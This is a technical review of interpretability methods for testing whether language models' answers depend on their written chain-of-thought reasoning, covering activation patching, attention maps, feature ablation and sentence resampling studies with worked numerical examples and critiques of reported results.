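The gap between the methods was 20.2 percentage points on two-hop questions and 6.6 points on six-hop questions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing is most misleading where the model performs best. However, the patching rate stayed between 75 and 79 per cent at every length, so the gap narrowed mainly because the text-edit rate fell. These figures imply a text-edit rate of 95 to 99 per cent with two hops and 82 to 86 per cent with six.

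The position of the altered step may explain part of this. When the altered step is the final one, the predicted answer is the altered name itself, so after a text edit the model only has to copy it. Half of the steps in a two-hop question are final steps, compared with one in six in a six-hop question. After any other step, the model still has further lookups to get right. A patch would benefit less from altering the final step because the original name is still in the text, and the model might copy that instead. Separate results for final steps would test this explanation.

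Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller model, gave the predicted answer after 54.8 per cent of patches and 67.6 per cent of text edits. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane put the gap at 9.9 points, although these two rates differ by 12.8. The model's patching rate fell from 68.4 per cent on two-hop questions to 29.7 per cent on six-hop questions. They take this drop to mean that a weaker model's written steps become mere narration as questions get harder.

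A more mundane possibility is that Qwen3-1.7B reads the altered name, uses it, and then gets a later lookup wrong. The test would count that as a failure even though the step had influenced the answer. The model passed the initial filter on only 120 of the 250 questions, so it often fails at this task even without interference. The text-edit rate also fell, from at least 77 per cent to at most 49 per cent, as it would if later lookups were failing.

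Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty with text edits in *Breaking the Chain*. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into an answer. In one task, the model marks a chemistry answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the score is the sum of the weights for the criteria that the answer meets. If a researcher changes one criterion from true to false, the correct new score is known, but models often failed to give it. Most of these failures disappeared when the researchers let the model pass its list to a tool that did the calculation. Many of the original failures may therefore have been calculation errors rather than disregard for the edited list.

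Their results also varied widely by task. Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer after 78 per cent of edits in a fact-checking task, 74 per cent in the chemistry task, 59 per cent in a task about tables and only 22 per cent when it had to predict a program's output. In the program task, the model could ignore the edited trace and work out the output from the code. The figures for invented lookups therefore can't be generalised to all reasoning. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's study is a short preprint on two small models from one family, and they acknowledge that mathematics and code may behave differently.

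### The layers at which the effect disappears

Patching the steps of Qwen3-4B no longer had an effect by layer 20 of 36. For Qwen3-1.7B the effect disappeared between layers 12 and 16 of 28. The steps may still have been important, because a patch at layer 20 changes only what later tokens can read from the step in the layers above. If those tokens already got "Brenik" from a lower layer, the patch doesn't remove it.

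The same steps can score nearly 80 per cent or zero, depending on the layer. A low score at one layer may show only that the model read the step at an earlier layer, so a researcher has to test every layer, including the lowest, before claiming that a model ignores its reasoning.

### Measuring lost probability instead

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patch every layer in turn but do not predict a new answer. They run the model on a prompt that contains reasoning and on one that does not. They then copy activations from the run without reasoning into the other run, at the positions of the reasoning tokens, and measure how much less likely the reference answer becomes. As a placebo, they patch the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. Let x be the prompt with reasoning and y the reference answer. At each layer,

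reasoning drop = max(0, log P(y | x) − log P(y | x with the reasoning tokens patched))

placebo drop = max(0, log P(y | x) − log P(y | x with other tokens patched))

They combine the two in the CoT Mediation Index:

CMI = max(0, reasoning drop − placebo drop) / (reasoning drop + placebo drop)

To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, they set the index to 0 if the drops add up to less than 0.0001, and never divide by less than 0.001. They call 1 − CMI the bypass score.

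The index compares the effect of patching the reasoning with the effect of patching other tokens, so it does not measure how much the reasoning matters. Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and so do drops of 0.006 and 0.002, even though those patches hardly affect the answer. If both drops are 2, the index is 0, although patching the reasoning cuts the answer's probability by 86 per cent.

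On 20 questions from StrategyQA, the index averaged over all layers was highest for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, at 0.123. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, compared with 0.0065 for phi-4, a model nearly four times its size. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues infer that training a model to reason matters more than making it larger. In most models, only a few layers showed the effect. On school mathematics problems, DialoGPT-large, an older dialogue model, scored from 0 to 0.87 and tended to score higher on problems that needed more calculation.

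Qwen3-4B scored exactly zero, even though Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that its answer followed a patched step more than three quarters of the time. The two studies used different tasks and counted different things as reasoning. In the StrategyQA test, the model wrote none of the "reasoning", which consisted of facts, sub-questions and evidence supplied with the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step." Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also report an almost total bypass on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but the prompt there included that last phrase and no reasoning for the model to bypass.

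The patches are also questionable. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues copy activations between tokens with the same position number, but the prompt without reasoning ends soon after the question. Most of the reasoning tokens therefore have no counterpart in it, and the first few are matched with tokens in the line that states the answer. A placebo patch on a token in the question has no effect, because it replaces the activation with an identical one. Both prompts begin with the same question, and a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point.

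Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low index at one layer does not necessarily mean the model bypassed its reasoning, because the relevant information may already have moved to other tokens. For the same reason, the index averaged over all layers will be low for any model that reads its reasoning in only a few of them.

### What a predicted answer adds

Even with better patches and placebos, a drop in an answer's probability would be weaker evidence than a shift to a predicted answer. Suppose that patching "Brenik" with activations from a run without reasoning lowers the probability of Sorpa from 0.9 to 0.5. The patch may have removed the name the model needed, but it may also have disrupted the step format or removed unrelated computation at those tokens. A placebo at other positions can't rule out these alternatives, so the drop shows that the tokens matter, but not that the model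 used the name.

None of these disruptions would be likely to make the model answer Ondra. The model normally has to register Quilm and look up Quilm's rival to give that answer, so an answer of Ondra is evidence that the content of the step mattered. However, the test misses cases in which the model used the content but made a later mistake.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) gave simple word problems to Qwen2.5-0.5B and copied the outputs of selected attention heads from a run with written reasoning into a run that answered directly. This moved the model's output towards what it produced after reasoning, while random activations did not. Activations from a different problem also moved the output in that direction, though less strongly, so part of the effect did not depend on the content of the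 problem. A comparison with random activations alone would have missed this.

A patch can also uncover information that the model had but did not use. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied activations from written reasoning into runs that answered GSM8K problems directly. They tried many positions and layers for each problem, and for all but six problems at least one patch produced the correct answer, even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one. Successful patches were more common when the original reasoning had led to the right answer, but finding them in failed chains shows that an activation may contain information that has little influence on the final answer.

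### Removing individual features

Replacing a whole activation changes everything it represents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, make a narrower intervention with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a small number of active features. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept. They run the model on a question twice, once answering directly and once after a chain of thought, and keep the question if the answers agree. They then identify the features that are active at the answer position in both runs, subtract them from the direct run, and measure

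Δp = probability of the answer before the subtraction − probability after it

A large Δp means that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after reasoning. Averaged over layers, Δp ranged from 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K to 0.92 for Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy. In the Qwen3-8B case, removing randomly chosen other features gave only 0.14 to 0.18. For Llama on ARC-Easy, removing randomly chosen features found only in the direct run gave 0.20, more than half of the 0.37 for the shared features, although Wang and colleagues describe such controls as close to zero.

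The amount of overlap between the two runs' features only weakly predicted how much those features mattered. Questions with above-median overlap were only 8 per cent more likely than the average question to have an above-median Δp. The effect also varied by layer, differing by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers of Llama. In a few examples that Wang and colleagues examined closely, some influential features had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

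But the test never alters the written reasoning. Its main version changes activations in the direct run, which has no written reasoning, and a second version changes them only at the answer position, after the reasoning is complete. If the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote the reasoning, the same features could still be active in both runs and produce a high Δp. The measure therefore shows whether the two runs end in a similar internal state, but not whether the written steps helped produce that state.

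Wang and colleagues compared Δp with other measures for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of logic questions. Δp had a rank correlation of about 0.10 with text edits of the kind Lanham and colleagues introduced, and 0.25 with FUR, the unlearning test. The highest correlation, 0.30, was with a measure that compares the model's internal circuits with its text. A higher score on that measure means less faithful reasoning, so unless Wang and colleagues reversed the scale, it and Δp tend to disagree about which traces are faithful.

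## Attention maps of reasoning models, and a check on them by patching

In patching, a researcher disturbs a model to see how its answer changes. Attention weights are easier to get, because the researcher can read them from an ordinary run and plot them as a heat map. Each row of the map is a token the model is processing, each column is an earlier token, and darker cells mean larger weights. Dark cells where the answer's rows meet the reasoning's columns mean that the model attended to the reasoning while producing the answer, but they don't establish that the answer depended on it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, made such maps for three reasoning models and then used patching to check for that dependence.

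### How a head computes its weights

The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. From each token's activation, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares a head to a memory in which the query is a request, the keys are addresses and the values are the contents stored there. For all tokens at once, the head computes

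Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ + M) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from getting too large, and the mask M stops tokens from attending to later ones. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

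The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. A heat map shows the weights but not the value vectors.

A small attention weight on a large value vector can contribute more than a large weight on a small one. Suppose a head in the pen problem puts a weight of 0.6 on "36" and 0.1 on "5", and their value vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 6. The contributions have lengths of 0.3 and 0.6, so "5" contributes twice as much even though it looks less important on the map. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a correction for the size of these vectors, but even a corrected map doesn't show what information they contain.

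The map also doesn't show what later layers do with the head's output, which they may amplify, transform or cancel. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases where a model was told not to use a particular word but was strongly inclined to use it. The model's attention to key words in the instruction was nearly the same whether it obeyed or disobeyed. The average weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it disobeyed, and the weight on "Do not" was 0.006 both times.

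A third problem is that a head can get information from the question indirectly. The vector at "36" may already contain some of that information, and if a head reads it there, the head's map can show weight on the reasoning and none on the question. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) add in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* that large weights sometimes fall on punctuation and separators, and that the pattern of weights may itself carry information that later parts of the model use.

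### The dispute of 2019

Researchers argued about attention maps, mostly those of text classifiers, well before reasoning models existed. In a typical classifier, a recurrent network processed the words in order, carrying information from one to the next, and a single attention layer then combined the results into one vector for the final decision.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with the gradient (how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word) and with how much the output changes when the word is left out. For film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with leaving words out, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. In a simpler model that processed each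 word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.67.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping everything else in the model fixed. First they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text, which often hardly affected the output. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the output almost the same. In one negative review, the model put a large weight on "waste". They found alternative weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same score. A reader shown the alternative weights would get a different explanation of the same prediction.

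In some cases, changing the attention weights did change the prediction. This happened when the model identified a patient as diabetic from medical notes, probably because a few words were decisive.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether a model's decision depends on the items with the largest attention weights. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and ran the final classification again. The item with the largest weight usually mattered more than a randomly chosen one, but removing it left the decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases. Some of this is due to redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic.

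Serrano and Smith next removed items in order of attention until the model's decision changed, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient. In ten of the sixteen models that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In models without such mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

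In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied mainly to Jain and Wallace, whose correlation results they found convincing. They objected to the search for alternative weights because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

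They ran four tests of their own:

- They trained models with equal weights on every word. On two news tasks these did almost as well as models with learned attention, so altering the attention there could show little.
- They retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a lot between runs, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found less striking.
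- They trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. They succeeded, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text.
- They fixed the weights from one model inside a simpler model that could not pass information between words, and checked whether those weights helped it.

The last test gave these F1 scores, which combine two kinds of classification error and reach 1 for a perfect classifier:

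| Task | Equal weights | Weights the simple model learned | Weights from the original model | Weights from the model trained to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film sentences | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on every task, while the alternative weights usually did not. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter for a task. This doesn't show that the original model based a particular prediction on those words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation cautious. They consider attention easier to defend as a plausible explanation than as a faithful one.

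The critics' warning about faithfulness therefore still holds despite the reply. The comparison between models with and without mixing also suggests that the maps fail because a word's vector may already contain information from the rest of the text when attention is applied to it. Transformers mix information between tokens in every layer, so the problem should be at least as serious for them. But none of the three papers tested this on a model with many layers of attention, and Serrano and Smith caution that other forms of attention may behave differently. The kind of task may matter too. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports a finding that attention agreed with other importance measures on tasks with two texts, such as a passage and a question, but not on tasks with one.

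### Accuracy with and without the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues studied R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-1.5B. DeepSeek distilled these models from the much larger R1 by training smaller existing models on R1's outputs. Each model writes a long reasoning segment and then an answer segment, which is usually a self-contained solution rather than just a number.

To see whether the reasoning helps, Zhang and colleagues compared normal runs with runs in which they filled the reasoning segment with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished. With greedy decoding, the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, were:

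| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 94.1% | 77.5% | 16.6 points |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 95.4% | 84.8% | 10.6 points |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 95.6% | 86.8% | 8.8 points |

Reasoning also improved the distilled models' answers on WildBench, a set of real user requests on many subjects. Another language model scored the answers. The full R1 improved only marginally.

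The mathematics figures cover only problems on which a model gave a complete, correctly formatted response in both conditions. In a first run with sampling, R1-Llama-8B gave such a response on 373 of the 500 problems with reasoning and 465 without it. When it failed with reasoning, it was often because the reasoning exceeded the limit of 10,000 tokens. Even if all 373 answers were right, the model would have solved only 75 per cent of the full set. The table therefore shows how much reasoning helps when the model finishes its response.

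The condition without reasoning also doesn't remove all written reasoning, because the prompt still told the model to reason step by step and the model could do so in the answer segment. This may be one reason accuracy stayed so high. In any case, a gain in accuracy shows that the extra text is useful, but not which steps the answer depends on.

### Length and the first token

For each model, Zhang and colleagues analysed attention on 100 samples per dataset. They averaged the attention weights over all answer tokens, layers and heads, then added up how much fell on each part of the earlier text. A substantial share fell on the reasoning, though less than on earlier parts of the answer, and relatively little fell on the question. Zhang and colleagues take the share on the reasoning as a sign that the reasoning plays a significant role in producing the answer.

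An attention head that spreads its attention evenly over the preceding tokens still gives a long segment a large share. If 2,000 of the 2,400 tokens before a word in the answer are reasoning, the head gives the reasoning 83 per cent of its attention.

The first token also makes the maps harder to interpret. Many heads put a large weight on it whatever the text says, a pattern called an attention sink, and all three models showed it. Because of the mask, the first token can attend only to itself. In these models it is a standard start marker, so its activations are the same for every problem and carry no information about the one being solved. Each head's weights must add up to 1, so the sink may take up weight that isn't useful elsewhere.

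The next table continues the invented example, first with even attention and then with half the weight on the first token and the rest spread evenly:

| Part of the text | Tokens | Even attention | Half on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0.04% | 50% |
| Question | 99 | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Reasoning | 2,000 | 83.3% | 41.7% |
| Answer so far | 300 | 12.5% | 6.3% |

The share of attention on the reasoning halves, although the head still gives a reasoning token as much attention as a question token. A raw share of 42 per cent could therefore come from a head whose attention doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains.

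Dividing each share by the number of tokens gives a fairer comparison. If real heads put 40 per cent of their attention on these 2,000 reasoning tokens and 8 per cent on the 99 question tokens, each question token would get about four times as much attention as each reasoning token, even though the reasoning would seem to dominate the map by segment. Zhang and colleagues don't make this correction, though they suggest that the question's low share may partly reflect its short length and its distance from the answer. Their finding that the answer attends more to itself than to the reasoning is also evidence against a special preference for reasoning tokens, because wherever the reasoning is longer than the answer, the average reasoning token must get less attention than the average earlier answer token.

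### Heads that follow the reasoning

Individual heads provide better evidence. Zhang and colleagues picked the ten heads in each model with the largest share of attention from answer to reasoning, and called them reasoning-focus heads. Most were in the middle layers: 8 to 16 in R1-Llama-8B, 14 to 22 in R1-Qwen-7B and 12 to 20 in R1-Qwen-1.5B. Eight of the ten also ranked in the top ten on WildBench.

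Zhang and colleagues recognised that a head could rank highly because the reasoning was long. Some heads in the earliest layers gave the reasoning a large share of their attention but spread it almost evenly, with no visible structure, so the researchers dismissed those heads as artefacts.

The middle-layer heads look different. Zhang and colleagues plotted one head from each of three models on three mathematics problems. Most of the nine maps show a diagonal line through the reasoning, because the head attends to the start of the reasoning when the answer begins and to later parts as the answer continues. The line often stops near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model has finished a solution and starts to check it or try another. Some maps have parallel lines, which may correspond to a second solution or a check.

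Evenly spread attention would not produce a diagonal, so length can't explain these maps. They are good evidence that the heads match passages of the answer with passages of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues go further and write that the heads recognise several solution paths and try to incorporate them into the answer. A simpler reading is that the answer restates the derivation and the heads track the passage being restated. The model could do that whether the derivation produced the result or justified one it had already reached.

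### The missing constant

Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning-focus heads could also help to find the source of an error within the reasoning. In their example, R1-Qwen-1.5B had to simplify

4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r)

and write the result as Ar² + Br + C. The correct answer is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model answered 6r² − 4r. Its reasoning contains the statement "C is 0".

Averaged over all heads, attention at this statement falls mostly on nearby words, which doesn't explain why the model made it. But head 2 in layer 16 attends strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored, giving it about five times as much weight as the average head does. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model confused the r³ term, which does vanish, with the constant.

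The head does show something that is lost in the average, but the full trace suggests a different explanation for the error. The model first expanded the brackets correctly and wrote −24. When it combined the terms, it left out the −24 and wrote 0r³ + 6r² − 4r. It said only afterwards that 0r³ could be ignored, which left 6r² − 4r. That expression has no constant term, so the model's statement that "C is 0" follows correctly from a line that was already wrong.

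The same head also attended to the correct −24. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the MLP after the attention layer may have mishandled it. That is possible, but the attention map can't show it. An explanation of "C is 0" has to begin with the earlier line that dropped the constant, and someone debugging the model from the map alone could easily trace the error to the wrong sentence.

### Patching the conclusion of the reasoning

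Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that strong attention doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the reasoning. To test for dependence, they used activation patching on a simpler task. In a typical pair, the clean run uses the question of whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and the corrupted run uses the same question about a hexagon.

OpenAI's o1 model generated 200 such pairs. Zhang and colleagues kept the 103 pairs whose possible answers were single tokens in all three models, then discarded responses that were too long. This left 59 pairs for the Llama model, 67 for the larger Qwen model and 22 for the smaller one.

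The model writes different reasoning for each question in a pair, so the same position in the two responses would normally contain unrelated words. Zhang and colleagues gave both responses the same closing phrases and added padding tokens to make corresponding segments equally long. This avoids the mismatched positions that undermined Sathyanarayanan and colleagues' patches, but the padding can change the model's output. To limit such changes, Zhang and colleagues discarded samples in which the absolute logit difference between the two answers exceeded 5 after alignment. Taken literally, this rule removes the samples in which the model is most confident, which are probably the hardest to flip.

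They then copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, one token and one layer at a time. The important token is the answer stated in the reasoning's closing phrase. In the example, they replaced the activation at the "6" that ends the hexagon reasoning with the activation at the "5" that ends the pentagon reasoning. The question and the rest of the reasoning were still about a hexagon.

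The patch tests whether the final answer depends on the conclusion already stated in the reasoning, but not whether the earlier steps mattered, because it leaves them unchanged. The patch could still change the answer of a model that arrived at 6 immediately, wrote a justification and then copied its stated conclusion into the answer.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Zhang and colleagues score each patch with the same ratio as in the Colosseum example, which they call the normalised logit difference. If LD is the logit of "5" minus the logit of "6", the score is

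NLD = (LD after the patch − LD in the corrupted run) / (LD in the clean run − LD in the corrupted run)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the difference in the clean run. In the one example that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, the score rose to about 0.5 at the most responsive layers.

Suppose that the pentagon run gives "5" a logit of 12 and "6" a logit of 8, while the hexagon run gives the reverse. The differences are 4 and −4. A score of 0.5 brings the patched run halfway, to a difference of 0, so the two answers are now equally likely. When the original runs are not equally confident, the same score can fall on either side of that line:

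| LD, pentagon run | LD, hexagon run | LD after a patch that scores 0.5 | Probability of "5" against "6" | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 0 | 50% | Neither |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 73% | 5 |
| 2 | −4 | −1 | 27% | 6 |

A score of 0.5 is thus a large effect for a single token, but it doesn't establish that the answer changed. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe a score approaching 1 as indicating a flip. They call the patch highly effective at flipping the answer, and claim in their abstract that such changes "can reliably alter the final answers". But they plot scores across all the pairs without reporting how many answers flipped, and that count is necessary to support a claim of reliability.

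The score could also understate how much the answer depends on the reasoning as a whole. The hexagon reasoning probably mentions 6 more than once, and the patch leaves the other mentions in place. The remaining half of the effect might come from those mentions or directly from the question, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two.

The effect was stronger when the reasoning ended with its conclusion in the same "boxed" tag as the final answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the repetition activates induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. For example, if 5 followed "boxed" the first time, these heads make 5 more likely to follow it again. If they are right, part of the measured influence is copying that depends on the format.

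### From comparison questions back to mathematics

The attention maps suggested that heads in the middle layers carry information from the reasoning into the answer. Patching gives this some support on the comparison task. In later layers, patching the conclusion of the reasoning has less and less effect, while patching the tokens just before the final answer begins to have one. Information about the conclusion therefore seems to move from the reasoning to the answer in roughly the same layers that contain the reasoning-focus heads.

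That overlap doesn't show that those particular heads move it. Layers 8 to 16 of R1-Llama-8B contain 288 heads, and any of them could be responsible. The usual check is ablation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes this as setting a head's output to zero, or to its average, and measuring what changes. The paper cites work on BERT, an earlier language model, in which most of the 144 heads contributed little when researchers removed them one at a time. A head with a striking attention map may also contribute little, but Zhang and colleagues never ablate the heads they identify.

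Zhang and colleagues also never patch the mathematics problems on which they drew the maps, and the result could be different there. In the comparison questions, a model can probably tell that a pentagon has five sides without any written reasoning, so the question can strongly influence the answer directly. On a harder problem, the model may depend much more on what it wrote. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over from these controlled prompts to ordinary ones, or from the distilled models to the full R1.

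The algebra error would be a good first case to test. If restoring −24 to the combined expression stops the model from writing "C is 0", the missing term caused the statement. Ablating head 2 in layer 16, with the text unchanged, would show whether the link on the heat map contributed to the statement.

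## Resampling, attention and attention blocking applied to the same sentences

Unlike Zhang and colleagues' study, *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applies all its methods to the same reasoning. It scores each sentence in three ways: by having the model rewrite the trace from that sentence onwards, by reading the attention weights, and by blocking attention to the sentence. The three sets of scores agree only weakly, largely because the methods change different things.

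Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, another of the models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. They had it attempt 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset ten times each, then picked ten problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one trace that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

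Resampling only works on problems where the model's answers vary. If a model always solves a problem, every sentence scores close to zero, even if the model used all of them.

### Resampling a sentence

To resample from a point in a trace, researchers delete everything after it and let the model continue to a final answer. Each continuation is a rollout. Bogdan and colleagues score a sentence Sᵢ as follows:

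1. Cut the trace just before Sᵢ and generate 100 rollouts. Each starts with a replacement sentence, Tᵢ.
2. Cut the trace just after Sᵢ and generate 100 rollouts that keep it.
3. From the first set, discard rollouts in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ.
4. Compare how often each final answer occurs in the two sets.

The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

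A′ is the answer in the first set, A is the answer in the second, and Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ means that the replacement differs in meaning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all answers of p × log(p/q), where p and q are an answer's probabilities in the first and second sets. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the model answers 31 in 90 per cent of rollouts and 29 in the rest when it keeps a sentence about Mara's pens. After replacements with a different meaning, it gives each answer half the time. The importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If 80 of the 100 replacements also reword the original and lead to the same 90 to 10 split, the score without the filter in the third step would be only about 0.03.

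The filter uses a separate model to turn sentences into vectors and treats two sentences as different if their similarity is below 0.8. That is the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different whether or not their meaning has changed much. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten different replacements remain.

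They also forced the model to answer immediately at each point, much as Lanham and colleagues had done. Calculations then had the largest effect. But an earlier plan may already have made a calculation almost inevitable, and a forced answer can't show this because the model never carries out the plan.

The rollouts also show how one sentence affects later ones. In one trace, the model compared how often the digits 4 and 8 appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book and then remarked that the difference seemed large. That remark made the model 32 percentage points more likely to write a later sentence about going through each step again.

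### Heads that attend to a few sentences

For the second measure, Bogdan and colleagues average each head's attention weights over all token pairs between two sentences. They then calculate how much attention each sentence gets from sentences at least four positions later. If a head attends strongly to a few sentences and little to the rest, these amounts have high kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a distribution has a few extreme values. They call such heads receiver heads. A sentence's score is its average attention from the heads with the highest kurtosis, usually the top 16.

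Averaging per token corrects for length but not for position. A late sentence competes for attention with more preceding sentences, but is closer on average to the sentences that follow it. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason for these two effects to cancel out, though they found no evidence that the effects invalidated the results.

The top 16 receiver heads tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. The average was 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, which means much of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

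Bogdan and colleagues also ran an ablation test on 32 problems. The intact model's accuracy was 64.1 per cent. Removing 128 of its 1,920 heads made no reliable difference. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy to 27.7 per cent, while removing 512 control heads from the same layers lowered it to 37.3 per cent. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more as a group than other heads, but the test doesn't show that any particular sentence they attend to matters.

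### Blocking attention to a sentence

For the third measure, the researchers leave the text unchanged but stop all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer. They again use KL divergence, this time to compare the model's predictions at each later token with and without the block. They then average the logarithms of these divergences over the tokens of a later sentence to measure how much the blocked sentence affects it.

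In the pen trace, a researcher could block attention to "3 boxes hold 36 pens" and see whether the model assigns a lower probability to "31" coming next. If the number 36 also appeared in a later sentence, the model could still get it from there.

Bogdan and colleagues use blocking to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another. The isolation is incomplete because the sentences in between also lose access to the blocked sentence. Their words stay the same but their activations change, and those changes may affect the later sentence. Blocking also puts the model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, which Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

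### Agreement between the measures

GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories by their function. The measures ranked the main categories differently:

| Kind of sentence | Forced answer | Resampling | Receiver heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Lower | High | High |
| Expressing uncertainty or backtracking | Lower | High | High |
| Checking earlier work | Lower | Low | High |
| Calculating | Highest | Low | Low |

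A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave similar results for resampling and receiver heads. Bogdan and colleagues did not repeat the blocking test on it.

Checks probably score low under resampling because they tend to come late, when the answer is often settled. Later sentences may still attend to a check, for example because it confirms a calculation.

For individual sentences and pairs of sentences, the measures had these average rank correlations:

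| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling and blocking, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Resampling and blocking, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver heads and blocking | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

The correlation between resampling and blocking was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, so the measures agree to some extent. Some of this agreement may be due to distance, since a sentence is likely to affect its neighbours most on either measure. Bogdan and colleagues call these correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the measures capture partly different kinds of influence. However, a correlation of 0.2 means one ranking accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. That is too little to support the claim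 in Macar, Bogdan and colleagues' (2026) conference slides for *Thought Branches* that the methods "converge on same sentences".

### One problem under all three measures

Bogdan and colleagues applied all three measures to a trace about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

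The model first calculates that the number has 20 binary digits. In sentence 12 it decides to check this, perhaps by looking for a leading zero, and in sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal. It gets 419,430 in sentence 32 and concludes in sentence 41 that the number has 19 binary digits. This conflicts with its first answer, so it repeats the arithmetic. In sentence 66 it suggests that leading zeros may explain the difference.

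Under resampling, sentence 13 is the most important in the trace. The share of rollouts with the right answer falls between sentences 6 and 12, then rises sharply at 13. Bogdan and colleagues print five replacements for that sentence. The two that led to the right answer both proposed converting the number, one explicitly to decimal. A third began by writing the first digit as 0110, which contains the fact the model needed, but its rollout ended in a wrong answer.

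The receiver heads attend most to sentences that begin a calculation or state an important result. Bogdan and colleagues use these sentences to divide the trace into stages, one of which starts at sentence 13. So far, the two measures broadly agree.

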